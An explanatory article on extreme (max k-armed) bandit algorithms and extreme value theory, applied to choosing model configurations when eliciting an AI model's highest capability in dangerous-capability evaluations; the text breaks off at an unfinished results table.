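# Extreme bandits and the search for an AI model's highest capability

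## What is an extreme bandit, and why would an evaluator use one?

An extreme bandit, or max k-armed bandit, is the problem of dividing a limited number of trials among several sources of random results when only the single best result counts. It is a variant of the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and imagines a gambler deciding which machines to play and how often. The gambler ordinarily wants the largest total winnings, but in the extreme version keeps only the largest single payout. Two computer scientists posed the problem in 2005 for software that repeats a randomised search many times and keeps the best answer. Researchers have since applied it to network security and automated machine learning.

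Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is a similar task. The evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network without help. There are many ways to run the model, each run costs money, and results vary between runs. If the model breaks in once after fifty failures, the evaluator has learned that it can, and the average over all fifty-one runs adds little.

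### Elicitation and the price of a run

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes several techniques. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, or pick the best of several answers. They can also use a scaffold, which is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques improve a model about as much as training it with five to twenty times as much compute.

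A configuration is one way of running a model: a choice of prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings and compute budget. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that omits these settings is only a claim about one testing configuration. They calculate that if nine separate settings each preserve 95% of what the model could have done, 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, only 39% remains. This assumes that the settings act independently, which they concede is a simplification (a large compute budget can make up for a poor scaffold, for instance). Still, an evaluator who gets every setting slightly wrong can measure far less than the model's highest capability.

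*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured the effect of a single setting, the scaffold, in a controlled comparison. It tested five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder of the two task levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the same tasks was only 6 points. One scaffold also came with a different set of tools, so Starace cannot attribute the whole gap to scaffold design, but an evaluator looking for the best configuration does not need to separate the two effects.

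The ranking of scaffolds did not carry over between models. A design that splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater beat the standard single-agent loop on the harder tasks for the Anthropic models, but not for the models from Google and OpenAI. So an evaluator has to repeat the search for each new model. The search is also large. Testing fifteen pairs of model and scaffold, with three attempts at each of 139 questions, came to 6,255 planned runs.

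Rules and guidelines for evaluators still call for measuring the top of the range. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to elicit capabilities in a way that minimises under-elicitation and matches the abilities of potential misusers. In its example guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, recommends that an evaluator with several versions of a model or scaffold run them all and use the one with the highest performance, or run a subset and justify the choice. This advice doesn't specify how many times to run each version before dropping it.

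If runs were free, an evaluator could give every configuration plenty of them. In the cyber tests behind AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average price, testing twenty configurations with fifty runs each would cost $10,000 for one task and $700,000 for a suite of seventy such tasks, all for a single model. AISI likewise attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats.

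Run length is also a setting, since an evaluator can spend the same budget on one long attempt or several short ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that the better choice varies by benchmark. Parallel attempts helped most on question-answering tasks and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps changing as it acts. In the cyber suite described in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8% of tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. No number of two-million-token attempts would have solved those tasks unless a model found a much shorter route. Bandit theory usually counts all trials equally, but one 50-million-token run uses as many tokens as twenty runs of 2.5 million. An evaluator can give every configuration the same budget per run, or count tokens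 instead of runs, but the standard theorems cover only the first option.

### The ordinary bandit problem

In a bandit problem, each source of random results is called an arm and each trial is called a pull. Here an arm is a configuration and a pull is one run of it. The player has K arms and a total of n pulls, where n is called the horizon. Each pull of arm k draws a score from that arm's fixed probability distribution, independently of all earlier pulls. The player doesn't know the distributions and sees only the score of the arm just pulled. A strategy, or policy, is a rule for choosing the next arm based on the pulls and scores so far.

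Fresh runs of one configuration fit this description reasonably well, as long as nothing carries over from run to run. The fit is worse when evaluators change the configuration between runs. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should study the failures, fix whatever is easily fixable and try again, but strictly speaking, each fix creates a new arm with a new distribution.

The original application of bandit algorithms was the design of ethical medical trials, according to Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). A doctor with several treatments wants to find out which works best while giving the worse ones to as few patients as possible. Every patient counts, so the natural goal is to maximize the sum of all outcomes. Website operators choosing which advertisement to show similarly want to maximize total revenue.

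Researchers measure success in this problem by regret. Streeter and Smith (2006), in *A Simple Distribution-Free Approach to the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem*, define it as the difference between the total payoff from pulling the single best arm n times and the total that the algorithm actually collected. Write μ_k for the average score of arm k, μ* for the highest of these averages, and N_k for the number of times the algorithm pulls arm k. Then the expected regret is

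$$n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\text{total score}] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu^* - \mu_k)\,\mathbb{E}[N_k].$$

The right-hand side shows why the arm with the highest mean is the best choice. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each pull of arm k adds μ* − μ_k to the expected regret, whatever happened before it and however many pulls remain. Nothing else about the arm's distribution matters. A player who knew the means would pull the arm with the highest one every time. A player who doesn't know them has to estimate them while wasting as few pulls as possible on poor arms, which is the tension between exploration and exploitation. Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky (2021) note in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* that several known policies keep regret to the order of log n, so the regret per pull shrinks towards zero.

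### When only the best result counts

*The Max K-Armed Bandit* (Cicirello and Smith, 2005) changed the goal to maximising the expected best single sample. Cicirello and Smith were working on search heuristics, which are rules of thumb that a program uses to look for good solutions to problems too large to solve exactly. Many such heuristics are partly random, so a program can restart one repeatedly and get a different solution each time. A program with several heuristics and time for a limited number of restarts must decide how many restarts to give each heuristic. Cicirello and Smith tested their answer in two scheduling domains. They focused on the best schedule because a bad one wastes only a little computing time and nobody ever uses it, so the average quality hardly matters. The paper won a Best Paper Award at that year's AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence.

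In one of Cicirello and Smith's problems, a program must assign start times to a project's activities so that the project finishes as early as possible, subject to limits on resources and on the delays between activities. They had five randomised rules, each of which builds a schedule one activity at a time and picks the next activity by a weighted lottery. Each rule was an arm, and each finished schedule was a pull. An evaluator's problem has the same structure, with scaffolds as the arms and attempts at the task as the pulls.

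Researchers then applied the problem in other fields. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) is motivated by network intrusion, where an analyst can watch only some machines at a time and wants to catch the one that suddenly opens an enormous number of connections. In automated machine learning, a program searches for a good learning method and keeps the best model it finds. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) treats this search as a max k-armed problem.

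Carpentier and Valko also gave the goal its usual mathematical form. Let X_{k,t} be the score that arm k would yield at step t, and I_t the arm that the algorithm pulls at that step. The payoff is the largest score among the n pulls, and the extreme regret is

$$\max_{k \le K}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le n} X_{k,t}\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le n} X_{I_t,t}\Big].$$

The left side is the expected best result of someone who knows all the distributions and spends all n pulls on the arm with the highest expected maximum. The right side is the algorithm's expected best result over the same number of pulls.

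In an extreme bandit, unlike the ordinary problem, a pull is worth something only if it beats the best score so far. If that score is y, a pull of arm k adds E[max(X_k − y, 0)] on average, which depends on y and therefore on the whole history. As y rises, less of each distribution matters, until only the tail does, the part that holds the rare, extreme values. An arm with a good tail may have a poor average. Carpentier and Valko observe that this happens often with heavy-tailed sources, whose largest values are far larger than the rest, and that algorithms for the ordinary problem therefore do badly on them.

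### Two configurations, and a winner that depends on the budget

Suppose an evaluator has two configurations of one model and a task with scores between 0 and 1. Configuration A is steady: its scores are uniform between 0.50 and 0.60. Configuration B usually goes wrong early and scores 0.2, but with probability 0.05 it finds a route that A never finds and scores 0.9. (The numbers are invented. An agent that mostly crashes and now and then gets nearly to the end would look something like B.)

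A's mean is 0.55 and B's is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235. By the ordinary standard there is no contest.

For the best of n runs, take A first. The largest of n independent draws from a uniform distribution on 0 to 1 is n/(n+1) on average, and A's scores are such draws, shrunk to a width of 0.1 and moved up by 0.5. With B, the chance that all n runs score 0.2 is 0.95^n, and in every other case the best result is 0.9. So the expected maxima are

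$$M_A(n) = 0.5 + 0.1\,\frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad M_B(n) = 0.9 - 0.7\,(0.95^n).$$

| Runs (n) | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 0.591 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.594 | 0.592 |
| 17 | 0.594 | 0.607 |
| 50 | 0.598 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.599 | 0.896 |

A is the better choice for up to 16 runs. With more runs, B is better, and soon by a wide margin, because A can never score above 0.6.

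Suppose an algorithm that looks for the highest mean has 100 runs. It tries B ten times, correctly estimates that B's average is very low, and uses A for the other ninety. Its ordinary regret is 10 × 0.315 = 3.15 out of a possible total of 55, which is small. Its expected best score is about 0.72, and most of that comes from the ten runs on B, which account for all of its ordinary regret. An evaluator who used B for all 100 runs would have an expected best score of 0.896, so the algorithm's extreme regret is about 0.18.

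The best arm thus depends on the horizon, which cannot happen in the ordinary problem. In *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016) give an example in which the best arm keeps changing as the horizon grows. They work with costs, so lower is better. Their example has an arm for every number s between 0 and 1, and arm s produces the cost s with probability s and the cost 1 otherwise. A smaller s makes the good outcome better but rarer. Over n pulls, the expected lowest cost of arm s is s + (1−s)^{n+1}, which is smallest at s = 1 − (n+1)^{−1/n}. The best arm is s ≈ 0.21 for ten pulls, s ≈ 0.045 for a hundred, and s ≈ 0.007 for a thousand. Nishihara and colleagues show that the best s shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, so a larger budget always favours an arm with rarer and better successes.

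An evaluator who ran a pilot study with five runs per configuration, then a full study of only the configuration with the best average, would almost always discard B. There is a 77% chance that none of B's five runs would score 0.9.

### What should an informed player do?

Regret compares an algorithm with an oracle, an imaginary player who knows every arm's distribution but not how individual pulls will turn out. In the ordinary bandit problem, the only sensible oracle always pulls the arm with the highest mean. Nishihara and colleagues distinguish three oracles for the extreme problem.

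The single-arm oracle pulls only the arm with the best expected maximum over n pulls. The formula for extreme regret above uses this oracle. The optimal oracle follows the policy with the best expected result over n pulls, and may switch arms in response to the scores so far. The greedy oracle chooses, at each step, the arm whose next pull has the largest expected improvement on the best result so far. Unlike the other two, it does not require the horizon in advance.

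Carpentier and Valko call the single-arm policy the optimal strategy, which is roughly right under their assumptions about the arms but not in general. Nishihara and colleagues show this with an example of two arms and two pulls, where lower values are better. One arm always returns 1/2. The other returns 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4.

- Two pulls of the constant arm give an expected lowest cost of 1/2.
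- Two pulls of the risky arm give 9/16, the chance (3/4 × 3/4) that both cost 1.
- One pull of each gives 3/8: a quarter of the time the cost is 0, and otherwise the constant arm limits it to 1/2.

Mixing pulls of the two arms does better than pulling either arm alone. A second pull of the constant arm returns the same value as the first, so it can't raise the maximum, but one pull guarantees at least that value if the risky arm returns less.

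The same thing happens with configurations A and B. At 17 runs, the single-arm oracle plays B throughout and has an expected best of 0.607. One run of A followed by sixteen of B has an expected best of 0.9 − 0.35 × 0.95^16, or about 0.746. The run of A uses up one chance at 0.9 but raises the floor from 0.2 to around 0.55. One run of A and the rest on B beats both pure strategies at every horizon from two runs upwards. An algorithm that followed this split would have an extreme regret of 0.607 − 0.746 = −0.139. Regret can be negative because the single-arm oracle, the standard yardstick, is not the best possible policy.

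The greedy oracle does slightly better on the same pair. It runs A first because A has the higher mean. It then chooses whichever option has the larger expected improvement over the best score so far, y (between 0.5 and 0.6). The expected improvement is (0.6 − y)²/0.2 for another run of A and 0.05 × (0.9 − y) for a run of B. These are equal at y = 0.54, so the oracle repeats A until it scores above 0.54, usually after one or two runs, and then runs only B. Its expected best score over 17 runs is about 0.749, and no policy does better on this pair.

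Looking only one step ahead can also go wrong. Suppose an evaluator has two runs and two configurations, one that always scores 0.51 and one whose scores are uniform between 0 and 1. The greedy oracle runs the constant configuration first, because 0.51 is higher than the uniform configuration's mean of 0.50. It then runs the uniform one, for an expected maximum of 0.630. Running the uniform configuration twice would have given 0.667. Even the single-arm oracle does better here, because it chooses the configuration with the highest expected maximum over both runs.

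If the same arm is at least as likely as every other arm to beat any given score, it is the right choice at every step and every horizon, and the three oracles coincide. Nishihara and colleagues remark that earlier work had assumed something close to this through its choice of distributions. Configurations A and B don't meet this condition, because A is far more likely to beat 0.4 and only B can beat 0.7. Nothing about the search for a maximum rules out such a crossover between real configurations of a model, but whether it occurs is an empirical question.

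Nishihara and colleagues also objected to measuring regret as a difference in scores. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference eventually goes to zero for any policy that returns to every arm often enough, however inefficiently it does so. Ratios of expected losses are also a poor measure, because the same mistake can give different results depending on how the good arm's losses are distributed. Suppose an algorithm wastes its first pull on a useless arm and plays perfectly from then on. If the good arm's loss is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, the ratio of the algorithm's expected lowest loss to the oracle's stays at 1/(1−p), because each pull of the good arm multiplies the chance of never getting a loss of 0 by 1−p. If the good arm's loss is uniform between 0 and 1, the ratio goes to 1.

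Their alternative compares numbers of pulls. If the oracle gets n pulls, and n′ is the smallest number with which the algorithm would do at least as well on average, the measure is n′/n. In both of the cases just described, the ratio is (n+1)/n, which tends to 1 as n grows, as it should. This version is useful to an evaluator because it shows how many more runs the algorithm needs. A ratio of 3 means three times as many runs for the same expected best result. They also use this measure in their main theorem, that no algorithm can match the single-arm oracle on every possible set of arms.

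An evaluator might instead want to reliably identify the configuration with the highest average score. Bandit researchers call this best-arm identification and treat it as a separate problem.

### Success or failure on a single task

Many capability tests have no graded score. The model either captures the hidden flag in a hacking exercise or doesn't. If each run of a configuration succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k runs fail with probability (1−p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

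$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the expected maximum of k scores that are each 0 or 1, so it is the payoff of an extreme bandit on a pass-or-fail task. The Future of Life Institute lists pass@5 results among the ways developers report tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, pass@5 is 23% and pass@50 is 92%. Three attempts per question, the number in Starace's study, would produce a success only about one time in seven.

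With pass-or-fail scores, the horizon doesn't affect which arm is best. The formula rises with p for any k, so the configuration with the highest success rate also has the best expected maximum, and all three oracles choose it. Unlike in the ordinary problem, further runs have no value after the first success. The conflict between A and B arises only with graded scores, which some dangerous capability tests have. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that McFadyen and colleagues include among their benchmarks, awards credit for 32 steps towards a final objective. A configuration that reliably completes ten steps and one that usually stalls at the third but occasionally reaches the thirtieth would pose the same dilemma as A and B.

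The formula holds for one task with one success probability, and it is easy to misapply to a benchmark average. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An evaluator could use the tokens for one long run on 25 short ones instead. If 5% is the chance of success on one particular task, the chance that at least one short run succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%, which is much better than the long run's 30%. But suppose that 5% is an average over a suite, and the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. Then 25 short runs at each task still solve only 5% of the suite, while one long run at each task solves 30% on average, including tasks the short runs never solve.

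## How do algorithms find the heaviest tail when scores have no ceiling?

Some scores have a ceiling, such as the number of steps completed in a 32-step hacking exercise, but others don't, such as the number of connections a computer opens in four seconds. Without a ceiling, one lucky pull can score a hundred times higher than any before it, and arms can differ enormously in how often this happens. The ExtremeHunter algorithm, which Carpentier and Valko introduced in 2014, looks for the arm with the heaviest tail, meaning the one whose chance of exceeding a high score shrinks most slowly as that score rises. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest or smallest of many observations. Whether AI models' scores have such tails has to be tested empirically.

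### The three limits of a maximum

The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, the central result of extreme value theory, describes the largest of n independent scores from one distribution. As n grows, the largest score tends to rise, so a statistician has to shift and rescale it to see whether its distribution settles into a fixed shape. If it does, and the shape isn't a single point, the shape must belong to one of three families, whatever distribution the scores came from.

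- **Weibull.** This is the limit for many scores with a ceiling. Configuration A from the earlier example, uniform between 0.50 and 0.60, belongs here: its expected best score after n runs is 0.1/(n+1) short of the ceiling.
- **Gumbel.** This is the limit for tails that shrink exponentially or faster, such as the normal distribution's. The maximum has no ceiling but grows very slowly. With exponentially distributed scores that average 1, the expected best is 7.5 after a thousand pulls and only 14.4 after a million.
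- **Fréchet.** This is the limit for heavy tails, which shrink like x to the power −α. The maximum grows like n to the power 1/α, so with a tail index of 2, a thousand times as many pulls multiply the expected best by about 32.

The Fréchet distribution has the formula

$$\Pr(Z \le z) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{z-m}{s}\right)^{-\alpha}\right\}, \qquad z > m,$$

where m is the lowest possible value, s sets the scale and α is the tail index.

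Streeter and Smith compare the theorem to the central limit theorem, which gives the normal distribution as the limit for sums, but this theorem is somewhat less general. The central limit theorem covers every distribution with a finite variance, whereas a maximum doesn't always settle into one of the three shapes. For example, configuration B scores either 0.2 or 0.9, so after enough runs its maximum is 0.9 and doesn't follow any of the three.

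### Algorithms that assume the whole distribution

The generalized extreme value distribution includes all three families, and its shape parameter determines which one applies. The earliest algorithms for the max k-armed bandit assumed that every arm's individual scores follow this distribution, so they had to estimate only a few parameters per arm.

Cicirello and Smith analysed the Gumbel case. They concluded that the best strategy increases the observed best arm's share of trials at a double-exponential rate relative to the other arms. Streeter and Smith (2006), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Algorithm for the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem*, allowed any generalized extreme value distribution and proved that a number of trials of order

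$$\frac{K \ln(K/\delta)\,(\ln n)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm whose expected maximum over n pulls is within ε of the best. The horizon enters only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand pulls to a million multiplies the exploration by four, and the gap to the single-arm oracle shrinks to zero.

The weak point of these algorithms is their assumption that individual scores follow the formula the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem gives for the maximum of many scores. In their other 2006 paper, Streeter and Smith tested this assumption on the project-scheduling rules that Cicirello and Smith had used as arms. For one scheduling problem, the formula fit the strongest rule's scores well, including the upper tail. For another, it greatly overestimated the chance of a very good schedule, and the real distribution was so erratic that Streeter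 and Smith doubted any simple formula would fit.

They also ran Cicirello and Smith's QD-BEACON algorithm, which uses the generalized extreme value distribution, on 169 hard scheduling problems with 10,000 pulls each. Its total regret was 609 units of schedule length, against 345 for taking the five rules in turn. It usually settled on one rule after pulling each ten to twenty times, then used the thousands of remaining pulls on what might be the wrong rule. Carpentier and Valko told their reviewers that the 2005 algorithm also gave extremely bad results on their problems, perhaps because it was hard to tune.

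### Assuming only the tail

Since only the tail matters to the maximum over many pulls, Carpentier and Valko make an assumption about high scores only. The starting point is the Pareto distribution, for which

$$\Pr(X > x) = C x^{-\alpha} \qquad \text{for } x \ge C^{1/\alpha}.$$

The tail index α gives the speed at which the tail shrinks, and C its overall size. Real scores rarely follow this exactly, so the assumption allows an error that fades as x rises. A distribution is second-order Pareto if, for all x ≥ 0,

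$$\left|\Pr(X > x) - C x^{-\alpha}\right| \le C' x^{-\alpha(1+\beta)}.$$

The new parameter, β, measures how fast the tail becomes Pareto, and an infinite β means an exact Pareto tail. Suppose C and C′ are both 1, and take the score that an exact Pareto arm would exceed once in a hundred pulls. With β = 1, an arm's true probability of exceeding that score differs from one in a hundred by at most 1% of that value. With β = 1/4, it can differ by up to 32%, and for the score that an exact Pareto arm would exceed once in ten thousand pulls, the difference can still reach 10%.

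The expected maximum follows in two steps. All n scores of a Pareto arm stay below x with probability (1 − Cx^{−α})^n, which is close to exp(−nCx^{−α}) when n is large. That is a Fréchet distribution with m = 0 and s = (nC)^{1/α}, and its mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \approx (nC)^{1/\alpha}\,\Gamma\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Here it contributes a constant that grows as α falls towards 1, and equals 1.35 for α = 3 and 1.77 for α = 2. Carpentier and Valko prove that for second-order Pareto arms with α above 1, the error of this approximation becomes negligible relative to the maximum.

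In an example with two exact Pareto arms, arm A has α = 3 and C = 8, so its scores start at 2 and average 3. Arm B has α = 2 and C = 1, so its scores start at 1 and average 2.

| Pulls (n) | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 27.1 | 56.1 |
| 10,000 | 58.3 | 177.2 |

A is better for up to 12 pulls and B from 13 onwards. Each doubling of the budget raises A's expected best by 26% and B's by 41%, so A's larger C matters less as the budget grows. With enough pulls, the arm with the smallest tail index always has the highest expected best, however small its C. This can take a very large number of pulls if two tail indices are close together.

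### How ExtremeHunter works

ExtremeHunter takes as input the number of arms, the horizon n and a number b that must be no larger than any arm's β. It first pulls every arm a fixed number of times, N₀. Before each later pull, it estimates each arm's expected maximum over the full horizon, adds a margin for error, and chooses the arm with the highest total.

The algorithm can estimate the tail index using a method from Carpentier and Kim (2013), *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*. The estimator counts the scores above e^j and above e^{j+1} for a whole number j. In a Pareto tail, the first count is on average e^α times the second, so the logarithm of their ratio estimates α. Of a thousand scores from arm B, about 135 exceed e (2.72) and about 18 exceed e² (7.39), which gives an estimate of log(135/18) = 2.01. Scores above a higher threshold fit a Pareto tail more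 closely, but there are fewer of them to count, and only two or three of the thousand would exceed e³. The estimator therefore uses the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees, within the expected noise, with the estimates at all higher usable thresholds.

ExtremeHunter estimates C from the share of scores above a threshold that depends on the estimated tail index. After N_k pulls of arm k, the threshold is N_k^{ĥ/(2b+1)}, where ĥ is the estimate of 1/α. The estimate of C is the share of scores above the threshold multiplied by N_k^{1/(2b+1)}. With b = 1 and a thousand pulls of arm B, the threshold is 3.16. About a tenth of the scores exceed it, and multiplying that share by 10 gives an estimate close to the true value of 1.

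Both estimates then go into the formula for the expected maximum, each at the upper end of its margin of error:

$$\text{index}_k = \big((\hat C_k + w_C)\,n\big)^{\hat h_k + w_h}\;\Gamma(1 - \hat h_k - w_h).$$

The margins w_C and w_h shrink as the algorithm pulls the arm more. If ĥ + w_h reaches 1, the index is infinite. ExtremeHunter pulls the arm with the highest index, updates the estimates with the new score and repeats until it has used all n pulls. Bandit researchers call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty. An arm can have a high index because it is good or because its estimates are still uncertain, and further pulls show which is the case.

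Small errors in 1/α have large effects because it is an exponent. For arm B over a thousand pulls, adding a margin of 0.1 to 1/α raises the index from 56 to 140, even if the estimate of C is perfect. The margin also shrinks slowly. With b = 1, halving it takes eight times as many pulls, while halving the margin on an ordinary average takes four times as many.

This is why the initial phase has to be long. Carpentier and Valko set N₀ to at least a constant times (log n)^{2(2b+1)/b}, which for b = 1 is the sixth power of log n. At a horizon of 100,000 pulls, that power is about 2.3 million, or 23 times the number of pulls available. If the constant were 1, the initial phase for three arms would need a horizon of about 127 million pulls. The constant can be much smaller, but it depends on the tails, which nobody knows in advance.

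### The guarantee and its conditions

For a large enough horizon, Carpentier and Valko prove the following bound on ExtremeHunter's expected extreme regret:

$$\frac{\text{expected regret}}{(nC_*)^{1/\alpha_*}} \;\le\; L\left(n^{-\frac{b}{(b+1)\alpha_*}} + \frac{K\,(\log n)^{2+1/b}}{n} + n^{-(1-1/\alpha_*)\log n}\right).$$

The asterisk marks the best arm, and L is a constant that depends on the tails. The denominator on the left is the size of the oracle's expected maximum, so the bound limits the relative loss. The term with K comes from exploration, and the term after it comes from failed estimates. The first term comes from treating the best arm's tail as exactly Pareto, and for large n it is larger than the others. With b = 1 and a best arm whose tail index is 2, the first term shrinks like n^{−1/4}, so halving the relative loss takes sixteen times as many pulls.

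All arms must have a tail index above 1. At 1 or below, even a single pull has an infinite expected score, so expected maxima can't be meaningfully compared. In their reply to reviewers, Carpentier and Valko listed the Cauchy, Student and gamma distributions as cases where the earlier parametric algorithms fail. Their own theorem doesn't cover the Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is exactly 1, or the gamma distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially.

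Transforming the scores can get around this condition. Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017) show in *Max K-armed bandit* that raising scores to the power r divides the tail index by r and leaves β unchanged. Taking square roots of scores with a tail index of 0.8, for example, raises the index to 1.6. The same run is still the best, but the regret is now a difference in square roots.

The condition on b is harder to meet, because an evaluator can't learn β from the scores. Carpentier and Kim show that their estimator of the tail index, which doesn't require β, comes within a tiny factor (a power of log log n) of the best accuracy possible when β is known. But ExtremeHunter also requires a bound on the estimate's error, and that bound depends on β.

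An arm's scores could be exactly Pareto up to a level that only one pull in a million exceeds, and deviate only beyond it. A thousand pulls of this arm would look just like a thousand pulls of an exact Pareto arm, though its β may be much lower. A companion paper, *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient* (Carpentier and Kim, 2013), proves a general form of this problem. Any distribution that satisfies the condition with a high β also satisfies it with a lower one, so the low-β class contains distributions arbitrarily close to those in the high-β class. No test can reliably tell the two classes apart across all their members, and no confidence interval for the tail index can be both valid for every member and as narrow as each member's β would allow. Excluding low-β distributions that are too close to the high-β class makes such intervals possible, but adds another assumption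 about the tail.

So the user of ExtremeHunter has to guess b. If the guess is too high, the margins may be too narrow and the guarantee no longer applies. A lower guess is safer but lengthens the initial phase, where the power of log n is 6 for b = 1, 8 for b = 0.5 and 24 for b = 0.1.

### ExtremeHunter's test results

Carpentier and Valko set b = 1 in all their experiments. They compared ExtremeHunter with UCB, a standard algorithm for finding the arm with the highest mean, and with ThresholdAscent, Streeter and Smith's algorithm, which assumes no particular distribution. The two synthetic tests had three arms each. For the exact Pareto test, they averaged 1,000 simulations of 10,000 pulls each.

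The three arms in that test had tail indices of 5, 1.1 and 2. ExtremeHunter eventually gave most of its pulls to the arm with index 1.1, but UCB found that arm sooner because the arm also had the highest mean (11, against 1.25 and 2 for the others). ThresholdAscent did not always find it within the 10,000 pulls.

In the other synthetic test, the arm with the heaviest tail did not have the highest mean. That arm returned 0 four times out of five and otherwise drew from a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.1, which gave it a mean of 2.2. The other two arms followed exact Pareto distributions with tail indices of 1.5 and 3, and the one with index 1.5 had the highest mean, at 3. UCB eventually settled on that arm and did worst. ThresholdAscent did better, and ExtremeHunter did best.

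The advantage in this test is much larger in expected values than in medians. By the Fréchet approximation, the expected best of 10,000 pulls is about 10,500 for the heavy-tailed arm and 1,240 for the arm with the highest mean, while the median best results are about 1,400 and 590. Because the tail index is so close to 1, most of the expected maximum comes from enormous scores that a typical set of 10,000 pulls doesn't contain. An evaluator who can run only one set of 10,000 pulls would usually see a much smaller benefit than the difference in expected values.

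For real data, Carpentier and Valko used recordings of network activity from five laptops in a company. Each laptop was an arm, and a score was the number of network events in four consecutive seconds. ExtremeHunter again beat both rivals. They told their reviewers that they ran this test only once because the data were a fixed recording with nothing to resample. A single extreme value can make extreme regret jump, so one run is weak evidence about which algorithm is better. One reviewer asked why they had not used the scheduling problems that both earlier teams had tested their algorithms on.

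### A tighter bound and a simpler algorithm

Although ExtremeHunter's relative loss shrinks, the 2014 bound on its regret in score units grows without limit. With b = 1 and a best tail index of 2, it grows like n^{1/4}. Achab and colleagues traced this growth to a loose step in the proof. To approximate the expected maximum, Carpentier and Valko had split the scores into an ordinary range and a tail, and had allowed for an error as large as the whole ordinary range, which widens with n. But after many pulls the best score almost never lies in the ordinary range. Achab and colleagues multiplied the error by that tiny probability, and it all but vanished. Their new bound on the regret is of order

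$$(\log n)^{2(2b+1)/b}\, n^{-(1-1/\alpha_*)} + n^{-(b-1/\alpha_*)},$$

which goes to zero whenever b is at least 1. It can take a while to start falling. With b = 1 and a best tail index of 2, the larger term is (log n)⁶ divided by the square root of n, which keeps rising until n is about 163,000.

The new proof also showed that ExtremeHunter's later updates are unnecessary, because for large enough n the initial phase alone identifies the best arm with high probability. Achab and colleagues therefore proposed ExtremeETC, for "explore then commit", which pulls each arm N₀ times, computes the indices once and gives all remaining pulls to the arm with the highest index. It has the same guarantee as ExtremeHunter but needs far less computation. ExtremeHunter goes back over an arm's past scores after every pull, so its running time grows in proportion to n².

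Most of the remaining regret comes from the initial phase. If an evaluator with a thousand pulls uses 100 on arm A from the earlier example, the expected best from arm B over the other 900 is 53.2 instead of 56.1. Achab and colleagues prove that neither algorithm can avoid a loss of this kind when b is at least 1 and the best arm has a much heavier tail than the rest (if its tail index is 2, all the others must be above 8). Their proof covers only these two algorithms, and they leave open whether a different rule for ending the exploration would do better.

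### Turning the problem into an ordinary bandit

Achab and colleagues also found a way to find the heaviest tail with ordinary bandit algorithms, which look for the arm with the highest average score. They keep every score above a high threshold u and replace every other score with 0. If u is high enough, the arm with the heaviest tail has the highest average of these new scores, so the algorithm will find it.

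For arms A and B, the new averages are 12/u² and 2/u once u is at least 2, so B has the higher average whenever u is above 6. Achab and colleagues give a more cautious general condition, which requires a threshold above 24 for these exact Pareto arms. At 24, only one in 576 pulls of arm B scores above zero, so a threshold high enough to be safe makes the search slow. Choosing the right threshold also requires knowing about the tails, including the gap between the two smallest tail indices. Achab and colleagues consider setting it from data a difficult question outside their scope.

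The new scores still have heavy tails, which can mislead an algorithm that relies on plain averages. Achab and colleagues therefore use Robust UCB, an existing algorithm that leaves scores above a limit out of its averages and raises the limit as pulls accumulate. It pulls each inferior arm only about log n times on average, whereas ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC need log n raised to a power greater than 4. But they did not prove a bound on Robust UCB's extreme regret. Even if an algorithm pulls inferior arms rarely on average, it can still use nearly all its pulls on them in an occasional run.

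They tested both approaches on three exact Pareto arms over 100,000 pulls and averaged a thousand simulations.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
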